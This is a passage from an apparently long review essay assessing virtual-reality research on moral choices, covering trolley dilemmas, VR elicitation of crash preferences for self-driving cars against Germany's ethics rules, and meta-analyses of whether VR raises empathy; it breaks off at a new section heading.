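The last column compares odds to adjust for the different starting points. Most people already pull the lever on paper, which leaves little room for an increase, so a gap in percentage points understates the change. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the students on the footbridge, the odds rose from 0.25 (20% divided by 80%) to 2.33 (70% divided by 30%), which is 9.3 times as high. By this measure, Patil's lever result is larger than Terbeck's footbridge result, although the two largest effects are still from the footbridge dilemma.

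The figures also help show whether a simulation changes what people want or only makes their choices more consistent. Someone who leans even slightly towards an option will pick it at least half the time, however erratic their choices are. Greater consistency alone can therefore at most double the share of people who choose it. All of the lever results and Terbeck's result fall within that limit. In Francis and colleagues' experiments, the share rose by a factor of three and a half among students and more than six among the public, so participants were weighing the options differently.

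### Why would more people push?

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the best-known explanation of why people treat the lever and the footbridge differently. According to the theory, a fast emotional response makes people recoil from harming someone, while slower reasoning favours saving the larger number. Pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional response and pulling a lever provokes very little, so people are usually willing to pull the lever but not to push the man.

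This theory seems to predict the wrong result in virtual reality. If emotion makes people refuse to push, a more emotional version of the footbridge dilemma should lead to more refusals. In Francis and colleagues' headset groups, heart rates rose by more than five beats per minute during the dilemma, well above the change in the text groups, but most people pushed. A defender of Greene could reply that people feel less horror at the thought of touching a computer-generated man than an imagined one, or that some of the emotion was fear for the five people on the track.

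Studies disagree about how arousal relates to utilitarian choices. Navarrete and colleagues found that more aroused participants were less likely to make the utilitarian choice, as Greene's theory predicts. Patil found the opposite, and Francis and colleagues found no relationship. In *You can’t judge me!*, an experiment with written dilemmas, more aroused participants made more utilitarian choices when the harm was direct, as on the footbridge, but arousal made no difference when the harm was indirect. Some of this disagreement may come from when arousal was measured. Francis and colleagues took their final heart rate reading after participants had watched someone die, so the reading reflects both participants' arousal while deciding and their reaction to what they had done.

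Fiery Cushman's theory divides the mind differently, into two processes that both involve emotion. One values an action by what similar actions have led to in the past. Pushing people has usually ended badly, so it feels wrong even to someone who knows it would help this time. The other predicts what will happen in the present case and values that outcome. Patil, Francis and their colleagues suggest that seeing the five people on the track gives their deaths more weight, enough to outweigh the aversion to pushing.

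Maćkiewicz and colleagues tested that suggestion by making the harm to the five less prominent in one experiment and more prominent, in both sight and sound, in another. People pushed at roughly the same rates as before. Only 36 people took part in the second experiment, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The reasoning behind the suggestion also has a gap, because participants see the large man too, and he is much closer than the workers. Cushman's theory does not explain why seeing five distant people should affect participants more than seeing his back.

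Most people were still willing to push when it took real effort instead of a joystick, which may feel too little like pushing. In a later pair of experiments, Francis and colleagues had participants use a robotic handle that simulated the force of a push, and then a lifelike sculpture that they could physically shove. Pucci and Gagliardi report that 54% pushed with the handle and 56% pushed the sculpture, compared with 63.3% who pushed with a joystick in the earlier experiment.

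Time pressure is not a promising explanation either. Greene's theory implies that hurried people should rely on their emotions and refuse more often. Liu and colleagues (2025) found something like this when they gave people a demanding mental task alongside the dilemmas, which cut utilitarian choices from 33% to 20%. Francis and colleagues also gave people ten seconds to decide in both formats.

### A voice, a joystick and a table of instruments

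Some features of the experiments, rather than anything deep about moral psychology, could have led more people to push. The voice on the virtual bridge told participants that "if you want to save the people you could push the large person". It did not mention that he would die, whereas the written version gave his death and the rescue of the five equal emphasis. The voice also told them that if they were going to push, they should do it now, although it added that the choice was theirs. Francis and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but reply that the virtual scene makes the killing explicit. But participants see the man die only after they have pushed him, so seeing his death can't have informed their decision.

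The practice task may also have influenced the headset group's choices. To check that the headset alone did not raise people's heart rates, Francis and colleagues first had this group use a joystick to push a virtual object whenever they heard a tone. In the dilemma that followed, the group used the same joystick, with a man in front of them and a voice that mentioned pushing. The people who read the dilemma had not practised pushing. In a follow-up, Francis and colleagues had 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a keyboard or a joystick and found no difference, but these people had not practised pushing either and had no figure in front of them.

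Participants may also have treated the simulation as a game. Francis and colleagues found that people who played more video games were no more likely to push, but this is only mildly reassuring because the groups were small and someone who never plays games can still recognise one. There was stronger evidence against the worry that the shouting of the five swayed participants. The shouting began at a fixed moment, and nearly everyone who pushed had already done so by then.

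Niforatos and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which it is harder to rule out that participants treated the scenario as a game. Another 30 people questioned a bomber who refused to reveal where his bombs were, once on paper and once in a headset. The options included leaving, psychological torture, physical torture and a mix of methods. When the bomber had escaped from prison and planned a second attack, participants chose physical or mixed torture about 3% of the time on paper and about 70% of the time in virtual reality.

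This result fits badly with the idea that simulations direct people's attention to outcomes, because lives were also at stake in the first interrogation, where the increase was much smaller. Niforatos and colleagues interpret the difference as a desire for retribution. The staging may have encouraged that desire. Participants played an agent in a tie and sunglasses, modelled on characters from action films, and stood beside a table laid with forceps and a syringe. People who know those films would expect the agent to use torture.

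### Is the virtual bridge realistic enough?

In a 2019 article that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, the philosopher Erick Ramirez argues that these scenes are too artificial to support conclusions about real behaviour. He asks for two kinds of realism. Context-realism means that the events are plausible and make sense together. Perspectival fidelity means that the participant experiences them as someone in that position would.

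Ramirez finds faults of both kinds in the best-known experiments. Nobody told the participants why they were standing by a railway. Patil placed them high above the tracks, with a view no bystander would have, and moved them through eight dilemmas in quick succession. When virtual characters died, the survivors stood still. In Navarrete's scene, the people on the track showed no sign of thinking for themselves, and the landscape around them was bare. In Francis's bridge scene, a disembodied voice suggested pushing someone, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have thought of it themselves. Ramirez thinks people notice such things and adjust their moral expectations, much as they would in a video game.

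Navarrete and colleagues presented virtual reality as an intermediate step between a questionnaire and real life. They did not claim that virtual choices match real ones, and they pointed out that real killings have legal, physical and emotional consequences that a simulation lacks. Virtual reality is fairly described as intermediate, but the choices people make in it need not be. A simulation can reproduce the urgency of a real emergency while leaving out what would hold people back. People could then be more willing to push someone in the simulation than in a questionnaire or on a real bridge.

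Terbeck and colleagues asked people whether they would make the same decision in real life and why. Of those who read the dilemma on paper, 78.3% mentioned consequences for themselves, compared with 61.7% of those who faced it in virtual reality. Anyone making this decision on a real bridge would have good reason to think about prison, so the people who only read about the dilemma seem to have been thinking more realistically in this respect.

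Few people have ever wondered whether a stranger's body could stop a train, and better graphics would not make the question less strange. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* raises the possibility that extreme and unfamiliar dilemmas make people reason in ways they don't use for ordinary moral decisions. The same work reports that people respond to the lever and the footbridge in the usual pattern when the harm is the loss of a job or income, so researchers could build simulations around events that people have some experience of. Domurat, a psychologist at the University of Silesia, suggests using immersion only when something it supplies, such as the viewpoint of the person acting, is part of the decision under study.

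Ramirez and LaBarge doubt that anyone can make the footbridge dilemma fully realistic, and they would object to the experiment if someone did, because of what it would put participants through.

### When the choice is real

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a real version of the trolley dilemma. Participants believed that five mice were about to receive an electric shock and that they could spare them by having a single mouse shocked instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Another group answered the same question about imaginary mice, and they were twice as likely not to intervene. Making the choice real therefore made people more likely to intervene, as virtual reality does.

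This is the best available evidence that virtual choices may be more realistic than written ones, but it is indirect because nobody took the mouse test in a headset. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the experiment also replaced people with mice and death with a shock, and many people who would never push a man off a bridge have no rule against shocking a mouse.

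Participants had also answered written trolley dilemmas beforehand, but their answers did not predict what they did with the real mice. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) reject the criticism that the experiment was too small, calculating that it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15. Among people who only imagined the mice, answers to the written dilemmas correlated weakly with the hypothetical choice, at about 0.21. The written answers did predict some of what people thought and felt while making the real choice.

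For value elicitation, predicting each person's real choice matters more than matching the average. A simulation could bring the share of utilitarian choices closer to the share in real life and still misidentify who would make them. A researcher could test this by giving the same participants the mouse dilemma on paper, in a headset and then with live animals, varying the order of the first two. If the virtual choice predicted each person's real choice better than the written one did, the case for simulations would be much stronger.

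Even a simulation that predicted behaviour perfectly might be a poor guide to values. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) let people earn money by allowing someone else to receive electric shocks. People were less careful to avoid causing harm when the money was real, although outsiders expected the opposite. Someone who takes the money is open to temptation, but she may still sincerely believe that she should have refused.

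Terbeck and colleagues cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as another case of people acting against their predictions. On paper, people said they would never give a stranger electric shocks because an authority figure told them to, but in the laboratory many did. The usual conclusion is that the situation overpowered values they really held, not that they discovered they valued shocking strangers. A voice on a bridge telling someone to act now could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

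### Which answer belongs to the person?

Terbeck and colleagues afterwards asked participants in their experiment what they thought of their choices. Seven of the 26 people who pushed the man thought they had made the wrong decision, compared with one of the 34 who did nothing. Some participants in the headset group put their choice down to error or impulse, but nobody in the paper group did. Half of the headset group said they would make the same decision in real life.

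If the seven who regretted pushing had not pushed, the share of pushers would have been 32%, close to the 30% who called it acceptable on paper. This calculation is rough, since the one person who regretted doing nothing might have pushed, and some of the regret may have come from seeing the man die. Still, it suggests that part of the gap comes from choices people would take back. The other 19 who pushed did not say they had chosen wrongly, so the experiment gives no reason to dismiss their choices as mistakes.

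The headset also changed what people paid attention to. When explaining why they thought their decision was right, people in virtual reality mentioned the people in the scene more often than readers did, while readers relied more on abstract principles and on consequences for themselves. It is surely better to think about the people who will live or die than about consequences for oneself. Whether it is also better than thinking about principles depends on which moral theory is correct, and no experiment can settle that.

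Much of the disagreement may come from comparing answers to different questions. Asking whether an action is acceptable is asking what anyone may do, while participants with a joystick must decide what they themselves will do in the next ten seconds. Francis and colleagues asked participants who read the dilemma both whether pushing was acceptable and whether they would do it. The answers were similar, which suggests that wording alone doesn't create the gap. But saying that one would push is still different from pushing. Terbeck and colleagues propose showing people the virtual scene and asking for their judgement without requiring them to act. If their answers resembled those of people who read the dilemma, the need to act would explain the difference. If they instead resembled the choices of people who pushed in virtual reality, the scene itself would explain it.

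Niforatos and colleagues hope that choices made in virtual reality will one day train AI systems to make ethical decisions, but their torture results are a reason for caution. A system trained on the headset data would learn to approve of physically torturing a repeat offender, while one trained on the same people's written answers would mostly learn to walk away or to use psychological torture. Developers also need to know what a system should be allowed to do. That question is closer to what is acceptable than to what someone does under pressure, because a company setting a policy months in advance does not face the pressure that excuses a frightened bystander.

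A researcher could still use the virtual choice to challenge the written one, by showing a participant both of her answers, telling her what differed between the two situations and asking which she stands by. The written answer should come first, because Patil's participants tended to carry their virtual choices over to paper. A researcher who began with the headset might never learn that the participant had previously held a different view.

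## What did virtual driving studies teach about values for self-driving cars?

Niforatos and colleagues hoped that choices made in virtual reality would one day guide AI systems. Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany had already begun to collect such choices for self-driving cars. A human driver who faces an unavoidable crash has a second or two to react, and people rarely blame her for choosing badly. Engineers have to decide long before a crash what a self-driving car will do. The same software may run in millions of cars, so a situation that hardly any driver will ever face will happen to one of them.

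### One score for each obstacle

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a foggy suburban road. Obstacles emerged from the fog, one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The car had no brake, so participants could only choose a lane with the arrow keys. The scene froze and went black just before impact. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups, which made 153 possible pairs when counting the empty lane as an option. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

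The researchers then used logistic regression to give each obstacle a single score, which they called its value of life. This is the logit model from the valuation surveys, with the obstacles' scores as the values and μ fixed at 1. The regression finds the scores that make the participants' choices most probable. The full model also adjusts for the lane the car started in and for any general preference for left or right. Suppose a person has a score of 2 and a dog has a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the person 82% of the time. If both scores were half as large, the prediction would fall to 68%. In the study, when participants had four seconds to decide, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicts that drivers would spare the boy 65.5% of the time.

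The researchers tested the model on choices they had not used to fit it. It correctly predicted 91.6% of those made with four seconds to decide and 80.8% of those made with one second. A model with a separate number for every pair did slightly worse, since it had only about six choices per pair to learn from. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that a single scale can adequately describe people's ethical decisions in such crashes.

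This is much better supported for easy choices than for hard ones. A cruder model, which gave all individual people the same score and did the same for animals, objects and groups, predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from drivers' preference for hitting objects over animals, and animals over people. The more detailed model's scores could be badly wrong for choices between two people. They implied that drivers would hit a man rather than a woman 41.8% of the time, but drivers hit the man in four of the five direct comparisons. Five comparisons prove very little, but choices between people are the ones that people disagree about.

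It is also unclear how a car should use a probability to make a decision. If it matched its choices to the model's probabilities, it would hit the boy instead of the man about one time in three, which no participant asked for.

### Numbers, age and the driver's own life

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) used a similar virtual car to study how people choose between groups of different sizes. It analysed the choices of 189 people with an average age of 24. With one man in one lane and two, four or six in the other, no more than 12 participants ever hit the larger group. Participants also spared children over adults and adults over old men. Because a child is harder to see than an adult, the researchers added a kneeling adult of the same height, and participants still spared the child.

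Most participants drove onto the pavement and killed one man to save several people in the street. The researchers had expected them to avoid the pavement, where pedestrians have not accepted the risks of the road.

In another set of trials, participants could drive off a cliff instead of hitting a group of two to seven people. About half were willing to do so whatever the group's size, and the others were most likely to switch when the group reached five. Other experiments produced very different results. Pucci and Gagliardi list one in which 82.2% of choices were for self-sacrifice and another, with 15 participants, in which nobody chose it.

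The cliff scenario reveals little about what people would give up, since they lose nothing by driving off a virtual cliff. Some participants also thought the car was too slow, at 36 km/h, to kill anyone, so they may have thought they were choosing between their own death and other people's injuries. Surveys had already revealed a gap between people's principles and their self-interest. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people thought the most moral car would sacrifice its passenger to save more pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child in the car with them. Yet they preferred to buy cars that protect the occupants, as *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* notes. The cliff scenario reproduced the support for sacrificing the passenger, but it could not test whether self-interest would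 override that principle.

### The same crash in words

Neither experiment included a written version of the dilemmas. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, added one and varied the way the dilemmas were depicted separately from the display, though most comparisons change both together. Each of 85 participants saw both a realistic road and a grey background with the obstacles described in words. Half saw both versions in a headset, with about four seconds to decide, and half saw them on an ordinary monitor with no time limit. In a second experiment, 93 people saw both versions in a headset, sometimes with four seconds to decide and sometimes with less than two.

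The format made little difference. Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and old people about 10%. The one clear exception was in the second experiment, where people valued the elderly more highly in the realistic scene than in words. Perhaps reading the word "elderly" made age seem more important than seeing a whole person did. But some participants said they had trouble telling the old figures from the other adults, so they may have mistaken them for younger people.

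Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. They are probably right about the main pattern, but the experiment could have missed smaller effects. The comparison of headset and monitor was mostly inconclusive, with margins of error wide enough to include a sizeable change in how people treated the old. Every participant also answered in both words and pictures, and someone who has just saved the child 20 times in one format may keep doing so in the other out of habit.

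This result seems to contradict the footbridge experiments, where far more people pushed the man in virtual reality than said in writing that they would. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that philosophers designed the footbridge dilemma so that a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives. A driver who must hit one of two people has no comparable way to avoid doing harm. The written version of the driving study also had people make the same choice with the same keys, rather than judge whether the choice was acceptable.

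### Two seconds to look

People's actions under tight time limits may not reflect their values. In Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues' *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel* (2020), 32 people in a driving simulator had up to two seconds to avoid either five pedestrians on one side or fewer on the other. Pucci and Gagliardi report that only 43% spared the five when that meant hitting one person.

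This result may reflect drivers' limited time to see and steer, rather than less concern for numbers when people have to act. Even when the other side was empty, only 62.5% avoided the five. No moral theory recommends hitting five people to protect an empty stretch of road, so the other drivers must have failed to notice it or to steer in time. Eye-tracking supports this explanation, since drivers under time pressure were less likely to glance at the sides of the crossing. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a later simulator experiment with 31 students, people made more utilitarian choices when they had more time. They also tended to steer right, which is unlikely to be a moral preference.

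The Osnabrück researchers had a similar check, using trials in which one lane was empty. Participants hit the only obstacle 2.8% of the time when they had four seconds to decide and 12% of the time when they had one second. The scores also covered only half the range under the one-second limit. On its own, the narrower range could mean that people cared less about the differences between obstacles, but pressing the wrong key more often would also narrow it. Any immersive method with a time limit needs trials like these, where one answer is plainly a mistake, because otherwise researchers could interpret accidental key presses as values.

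### What did immersion add to 40 million answers?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, while the Osnabrück researchers were testing a few dozen people at a time. Visitors to a website saw simple overhead drawings of a crash and chose who should die. According to MIT News, they most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

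Participants in the virtual driving studies had the same three preferences as the website's users, which makes it harder to dismiss the website's results as a reaction to cartoons. But the drawings were enough to give developers the ranking, and the website also revealed patterns that a laboratory in one German city could not, such as a weaker preference for the young in a cluster of countries that includes much of Asia. Immersion mainly added evidence of how badly people choose when they are rushed.

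In Faulhaber's experiment, 15 of the 216 recruits did not finish, either because of nausea or because they objected to the task. Some were uncomfortable about hitting virtual people at all, which is itself a moral view, but the results don't include it.

Agreement between the two methods is also less reassuring because both made people choose between two victims. Based on experiments with a revised task, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format makes people appear to want cars to treat lives unequally. In the virtual driving task, participants who thought age should not count could express this only by choosing at random or always staying in the same lane, and a more realistic simulation would not have given them another way to answer.

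### From a preference to a rule

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, car company managers and a bishop, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. The rules in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) agree with the virtual drivers on some points and flatly contradict them on others:

| Choice | What most virtual drivers did | The commission's position |
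|---|---|---|
| A person or an animal | Spared the person | Protect the person |
| One person or several | Spared the larger group | Software may aim to reduce injuries in general, but must not offset one victim against another |
| A child or an adult | Spared the child | Age must not count |
| A man or a woman | Spared the woman somewhat more often | Gender must not count |
| One person on the pavement or several in the road | Drove onto the pavement | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
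| The driver or a large group | Sacrificed the driver | Nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves |

The commission relied on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. It distinguished this from general programming to reduce casualties, reasoning that if engineers write the software before anyone knows who will be in a crash, and the software lowers everyone's risk equally, then it is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination. It still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and its members could not agree about cases in which all of the people are already in danger.

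A rule that favours the young fails the commission's test because it raises the risk to anyone who is old today. One could reply that everybody is young first, so each person would gain from the rule early in life and lose from it later, but this argument doesn't support a rule that favours women.

In a commentary on Sütfeld's first experiment, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) argues that engineers should not follow elicited choices at all, because what people do in a crash does not show what anyone ought to do. He adds that people think badly under pressure, whereas engineers have plenty of time and can be expected to make better decisions. He would start from one of the best available moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism.

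In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply that philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and that each theory has awkward results. A utilitarian car might steer toward a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because she is more likely to survive, and so penalize her for being careful. They see elicited values as a starting point that engineers can correct. Their model has few parameters, each with a clear meaning, so a regulator could remove any factor that the law forbids. They also argue that participants' choices when given four seconds to decide were too consistent to have come from a breakdown in thinking.

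Consistency does not show that a choice is right, but there is better evidence against Keeling's worry about pressure. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann and colleagues report that the choices people made in virtual reality correlated strongly with how acceptable they seemed to observers who were not driving. Observers can share a prejudice, though, so Keeling's point about what ought to be done still stands. People who approve of a driver's choice may also not approve of the same choice by a machine. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, people judged decisions in a crash less permissible when an AI made them than when a human driver did.

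Giving all single people the same score would correct the first experiment's model by removing age and gender. The cruder model that did this was almost as accurate as the full one, but few of the choices in that experiment were between two people. In the 2019 experiments, many more choices were between two people, and age mattered more than anything else. A car that followed the commission's rule would therefore often do something that most participants would not. That is a reason for a government to explain the rule carefully, but not to abandon it.

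Elicited values could be most useful where the commission's rules give no numbers. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it will almost certainly kill a dog unless it takes a 5% risk of injuring a person. A ban on discrimination does not answer this question, and the public's view seems a reasonable place to start. Sütfeld's and Faulhaber's experiments did not vary the probability of harm, but others did. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one set in which people made fewer utilitarian choices as the risk to the driver rose. Participants in those experiments weighed drivers against pedestrians, so the results do not answer the question about the dog, but researchers could use the same method to study it.

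### Ordinary traffic and imagined journeys

Recent research has moved from fatal crashes to everyday driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge traffic scenes that varied in the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. For example, the driver might be drunk or rushing an injured passenger to hospital. The first experiment compared written scenes with video clips among 457 professional ethicists, and the second, with members of the public, included 360-degree scenes. The driver's character had the strongest and most consistent effect on judgements. The ethicists mostly agreed about the scenes even though they favoured different moral theories, which suggests that engineers could find more common ground in ordinary driving than in trolley problems.

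Here the format did change how much weight people gave to character, rules and collisions, though not in a single direction. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different kinds of moral information. The finding that text works as well as a headset may therefore hold only for choices that a few words can describe completely, such as between a child in one lane and an adult in the other, and not for behavior that is harder to describe, such as how aggressively a car merges.

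*Beyond Driving* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explored what people would do with their time in a fully self-driving car, and did not ask them to choose a victim. Nine people kept a travel diary for a week, wrote scripts about journeys in such a car and then acted them out in a mock cabin with mixed reality, which adds virtual images to real surroundings. What they would do depended on what came before and after each journey, which a questionnaire about "travel time" tends to leave out. The method starts from participants' own lives rather than a street scene made by a designer, and it lets them raise concerns that the researchers had not thought of. But the study had no comparison group, so the diary alone might have produced most of the same insights.

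## Does virtual reality increase empathy, and does it last?

Participants knew little about the people on the virtual tracks and roads beyond how many there were and what they looked like. Film-makers and charities, by contrast, use virtual reality to acquaint viewers with someone whose life is unlike their own. Chris Milk, who co-created a 360-degree film about Syrian refugee children, called virtual reality the "ultimate empathy machine" in a 2015 TED Talk. If he was right, a simulation could help in public consultations, where people often judge policies that mostly affect others.

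Empathy takes at least two forms. Emotional empathy means feeling an emotion in response to another person's situation, such as sadness at the sight of a child in a refugee camp. Cognitive empathy means understanding what the other person thinks and feels, such as knowing that the child misses school. Both differ from an attitude towards refugees in general, and someone can have both kinds of empathy and a favourable attitude without donating any money.

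### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about which kind of empathy virtual reality increases. Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) found a gain in cognitive empathy only. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021), in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, pooled 43 studies with 5,644 participants and found the reverse. Lee, Shin and Gil (2024) concluded that emotional empathy rises and then returns to its original level, while gains in cognitive empathy last. They also found that ordinary video raised emotional empathy as much as virtual reality did. The largest review, Canet and Marin-Garcia's *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (2025), covers 85 studies with 11,746 participants, and its results, like Martingano and colleagues', favour emotional empathy.

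Most of these researchers report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). An effect of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

Ventura's analysis is the smallest of the four and exists in two versions. The page proofs of *Virtual Reality as a Medium to Elicit Empathy*, which still contain author queries, give an average rise in empathy of 0.44, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.81. The published article gives a rise of 0.21, with a margin from −0.37 to 0.79. The lower figure is therefore the corrected one, and because its margin includes zero, it is not evidence of a rise. Both versions give an effect of 0.51 on perspective-taking, a form of cognitive empathy.

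Even that figure is based on little evidence. Ventura and colleagues found only seven usable articles, with 335 participants, and only one had a control group. The others compared the same people before and after the virtual reality experience. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about empathy, tours a simulation of dementia and then gets the same questionnaire again can guess what result the researchers hope for. According to Canet and Marin-Garcia, only three of the articles measured cognitive empathy. In one of them, cognitive empathy rose more than emotional empathy only when students took the part of a fellow student they would later meet. In another, the simulation was part of a longer programme for people caring for someone with dementia.

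Lee's team had 16 results on cognitive empathy, many of them from the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire written for health professionals. The team counted it as a cognitive measure, although one of its three parts concerns compassionate care. Some of the gain in "cognitive" empathy may therefore have been in emotional empathy.

Critics suggested that Martingano's analysis missed gains in cognitive empathy because it included less immersive experiences, such as audio-only simulations. Canet and Marin-Garcia included only headset studies and got a similar result, so this is probably not the explanation.

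"Emotional but not cognitive" is also too strong a summary of their figures. The average effect was 0.45 for emotional empathy, from 28 studies, and 0.20 for cognitive empathy, from 12. The implied margin of error for the cognitive figure runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the true effects could be equal. The questionnaires may also detect changes in emotional empathy more easily. Many studies measured it by asking how touched or sympathetic people felt during the experience, while the most common cognitive measure covers general habits, such as how often someone finds it difficult to see another person's side. A viewer could learn a lot about one refugee from ten minutes in a headset without changing her answers about her general habits.

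### What the largest average contains

Canet and Marin-Garcia calculated separate average effects for two groups of studies rather than one overall effect for all 85. For the 66 studies that earlier meta-analyses had covered, the average was 0.44, which means that the typical participant in the more immersive condition scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group. For the 19 newer studies, it was 0.36. The results varied far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences between them, was 83% for the older group and 86% for the newer one.

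Results also depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | 28 | 0.45 | 86% |
| Cognitive empathy | 12 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Attitudes | 45 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Intention to help | 21 | 0.47 | 95% |
| Helping behaviour | 9 | 0.14 | 22% |

The effect on people's intentions was about three times the effect on their behavior. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pattern fits the hypothetical bias that economists found in studies of yogurt and rainforests.

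The averages mix different comparisons. Some studies compared a headset with a screen, some compared people before and after, and others put everyone in a headset and varied the colour of the virtual body. An average of 0.44 is therefore not a measure of virtual reality's advantage over text. In the studies that compared those two, the average advantage was 0.45, but the results were so scattered that it could easily have been chance. In one study, about bullying in a school toilet, readers felt far more for the victim than participants in the headset did. The victim was behind a cubicle door, so participants in the headset never saw him, while readers had to imagine him. After Canet and Marin-Garcia removed this result and two extreme ones that favoured the headset, the headset's advantage was 0.30 and statistically significant.

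Headsets had an advantage of 0.53 over ordinary screens. The advantage was smaller and uncertain when screen viewers could also look around the scene. Martingano and colleagues had found that virtual reality was no better than reading about people and imagining their experiences, and that cheap cardboard headsets worked as well as expensive ones.

Publication bias probably inflates all these figures, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Canet and Marin-Garcia used funnel plots, which can reveal missing small studies, to look for outliers, but they describe no formal test for publication bias. They also excluded dissertations and conference papers, which more often report disappointing results. In at least two cases, they had to omit an outcome because the original researchers found no significant effect and so did not report the numbers.

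Most participants were students. In the nine studies that recruited from the general public, the average effect was 0.29 and not statistically significant, which matters for anyone planning a public consultation. The analysis also cannot show whether any effect lasts, because Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the experience and excluded follow-up results from days or weeks later.

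### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

Fernanda Herrera, a co-author of Martingano's meta-analysis, also led one of the few experiments to follow people for more than two weeks. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 117 people, average age 23, who had all followed the same story for about 15 minutes. In the story, they lose their job, sell their belongings, leave their flat because they cannot pay the rent, and sleep in a car until the police take it. They then ride a bus all night to keep warm. One man on the bus may come too close, and another may try to steal their backpack.

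One group read the story and imagined it happening to them. The other experienced it in a headset and did small tasks along the way. For example, readers imagined how hard it would be to find a toothbrush in a crowded car, while the headset group had to look around the car until they found it.

Afterwards the researchers described a real proposal to fund affordable housing and reminded participants that it would raise their taxes. Both groups rated their support for it equally. Then each participant, alone in the room, could sign a petition for it. In the headset group, 49 of 60 people signed (82%), compared with 35 of 57 readers (61%). The true gap is plausibly between about 4 and 36 percentage points. Participants learned only after the experiment that the petition was not real.

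Participants could also donate up to $10 of their study payment to a homeless shelter. The headset group offered $6.02 on average and the readers $5.44, a difference that could be due to chance. So the groups differed when helping meant signing their name and perhaps paying some future tax, but not clearly when it meant giving money that day.

The researchers emailed everyone a questionnaire two, four and eight weeks later. It measured empathy on a seven-point scale and attitudes on a nine-point scale. The attitude items included whether most homeless people could have avoided becoming homeless.

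| Average score | Same day | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, headset | 6.56 | 6.54 | 6.40 | 6.35 |
| Attitudes, reading | 6.39 | 5.98 | 6.00 | 6.07 |
| Empathy, headset | 5.29 | 4.90 | 4.87 | 4.99 |
| Empathy, reading | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.53 | 4.43 |

Herrera and colleagues conclude that the headset's advantage lasted for attitudes but not for empathy, though the averages suggest something closer to the reverse. The gap in attitudes was 0.56 points after two weeks but only 0.28 after eight, which could easily be chance. The gap in empathy was 0.49 points on the day and 0.56 after eight weeks, which a simple comparison suggests is probably not chance. The discrepancy seems to come from the statistical model, which tested whether the gap in empathy changed over time. That gap changed little, which means it had not disappeared.

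This is still modest evidence of lasting empathy. The questions were about how people had felt during the exercise, so two months later they may have been remembering a feeling rather than having one. The experiment also doesn't show that the headset improved anyone's attitudes, because the researchers had not measured attitudes beforehand, as R&D World notes. Scores in both groups fell slightly over the eight weeks.

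A second experiment, with 439 people aged 15 to 88, added two groups. One played through the story on a desktop computer, and the other read facts about local homelessness, with tables and charts but no story. All three groups that followed the story reported more empathy than the group that read the facts, and they did not differ from one another. More people signed the petition after using the headset than after reading the story or using the desktop version. But the researchers do not claim in their summary that the headset produced more signatures than the facts. That comparison matters more for a consultation, because organisers already hand out fact sheets.

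Later work at the same laboratory suggests the effect depends on how much people move in the headset. According to the Stanford Virtual Human Interaction Lab's *Empathy and Perspective Taking*, participants who moved a lot during the simulation helped the homeless more than a control group did, while those who moved little helped no more than the control group. But nobody assigned participants to move more or less, so those who already cared may have moved more.

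### Weeks later

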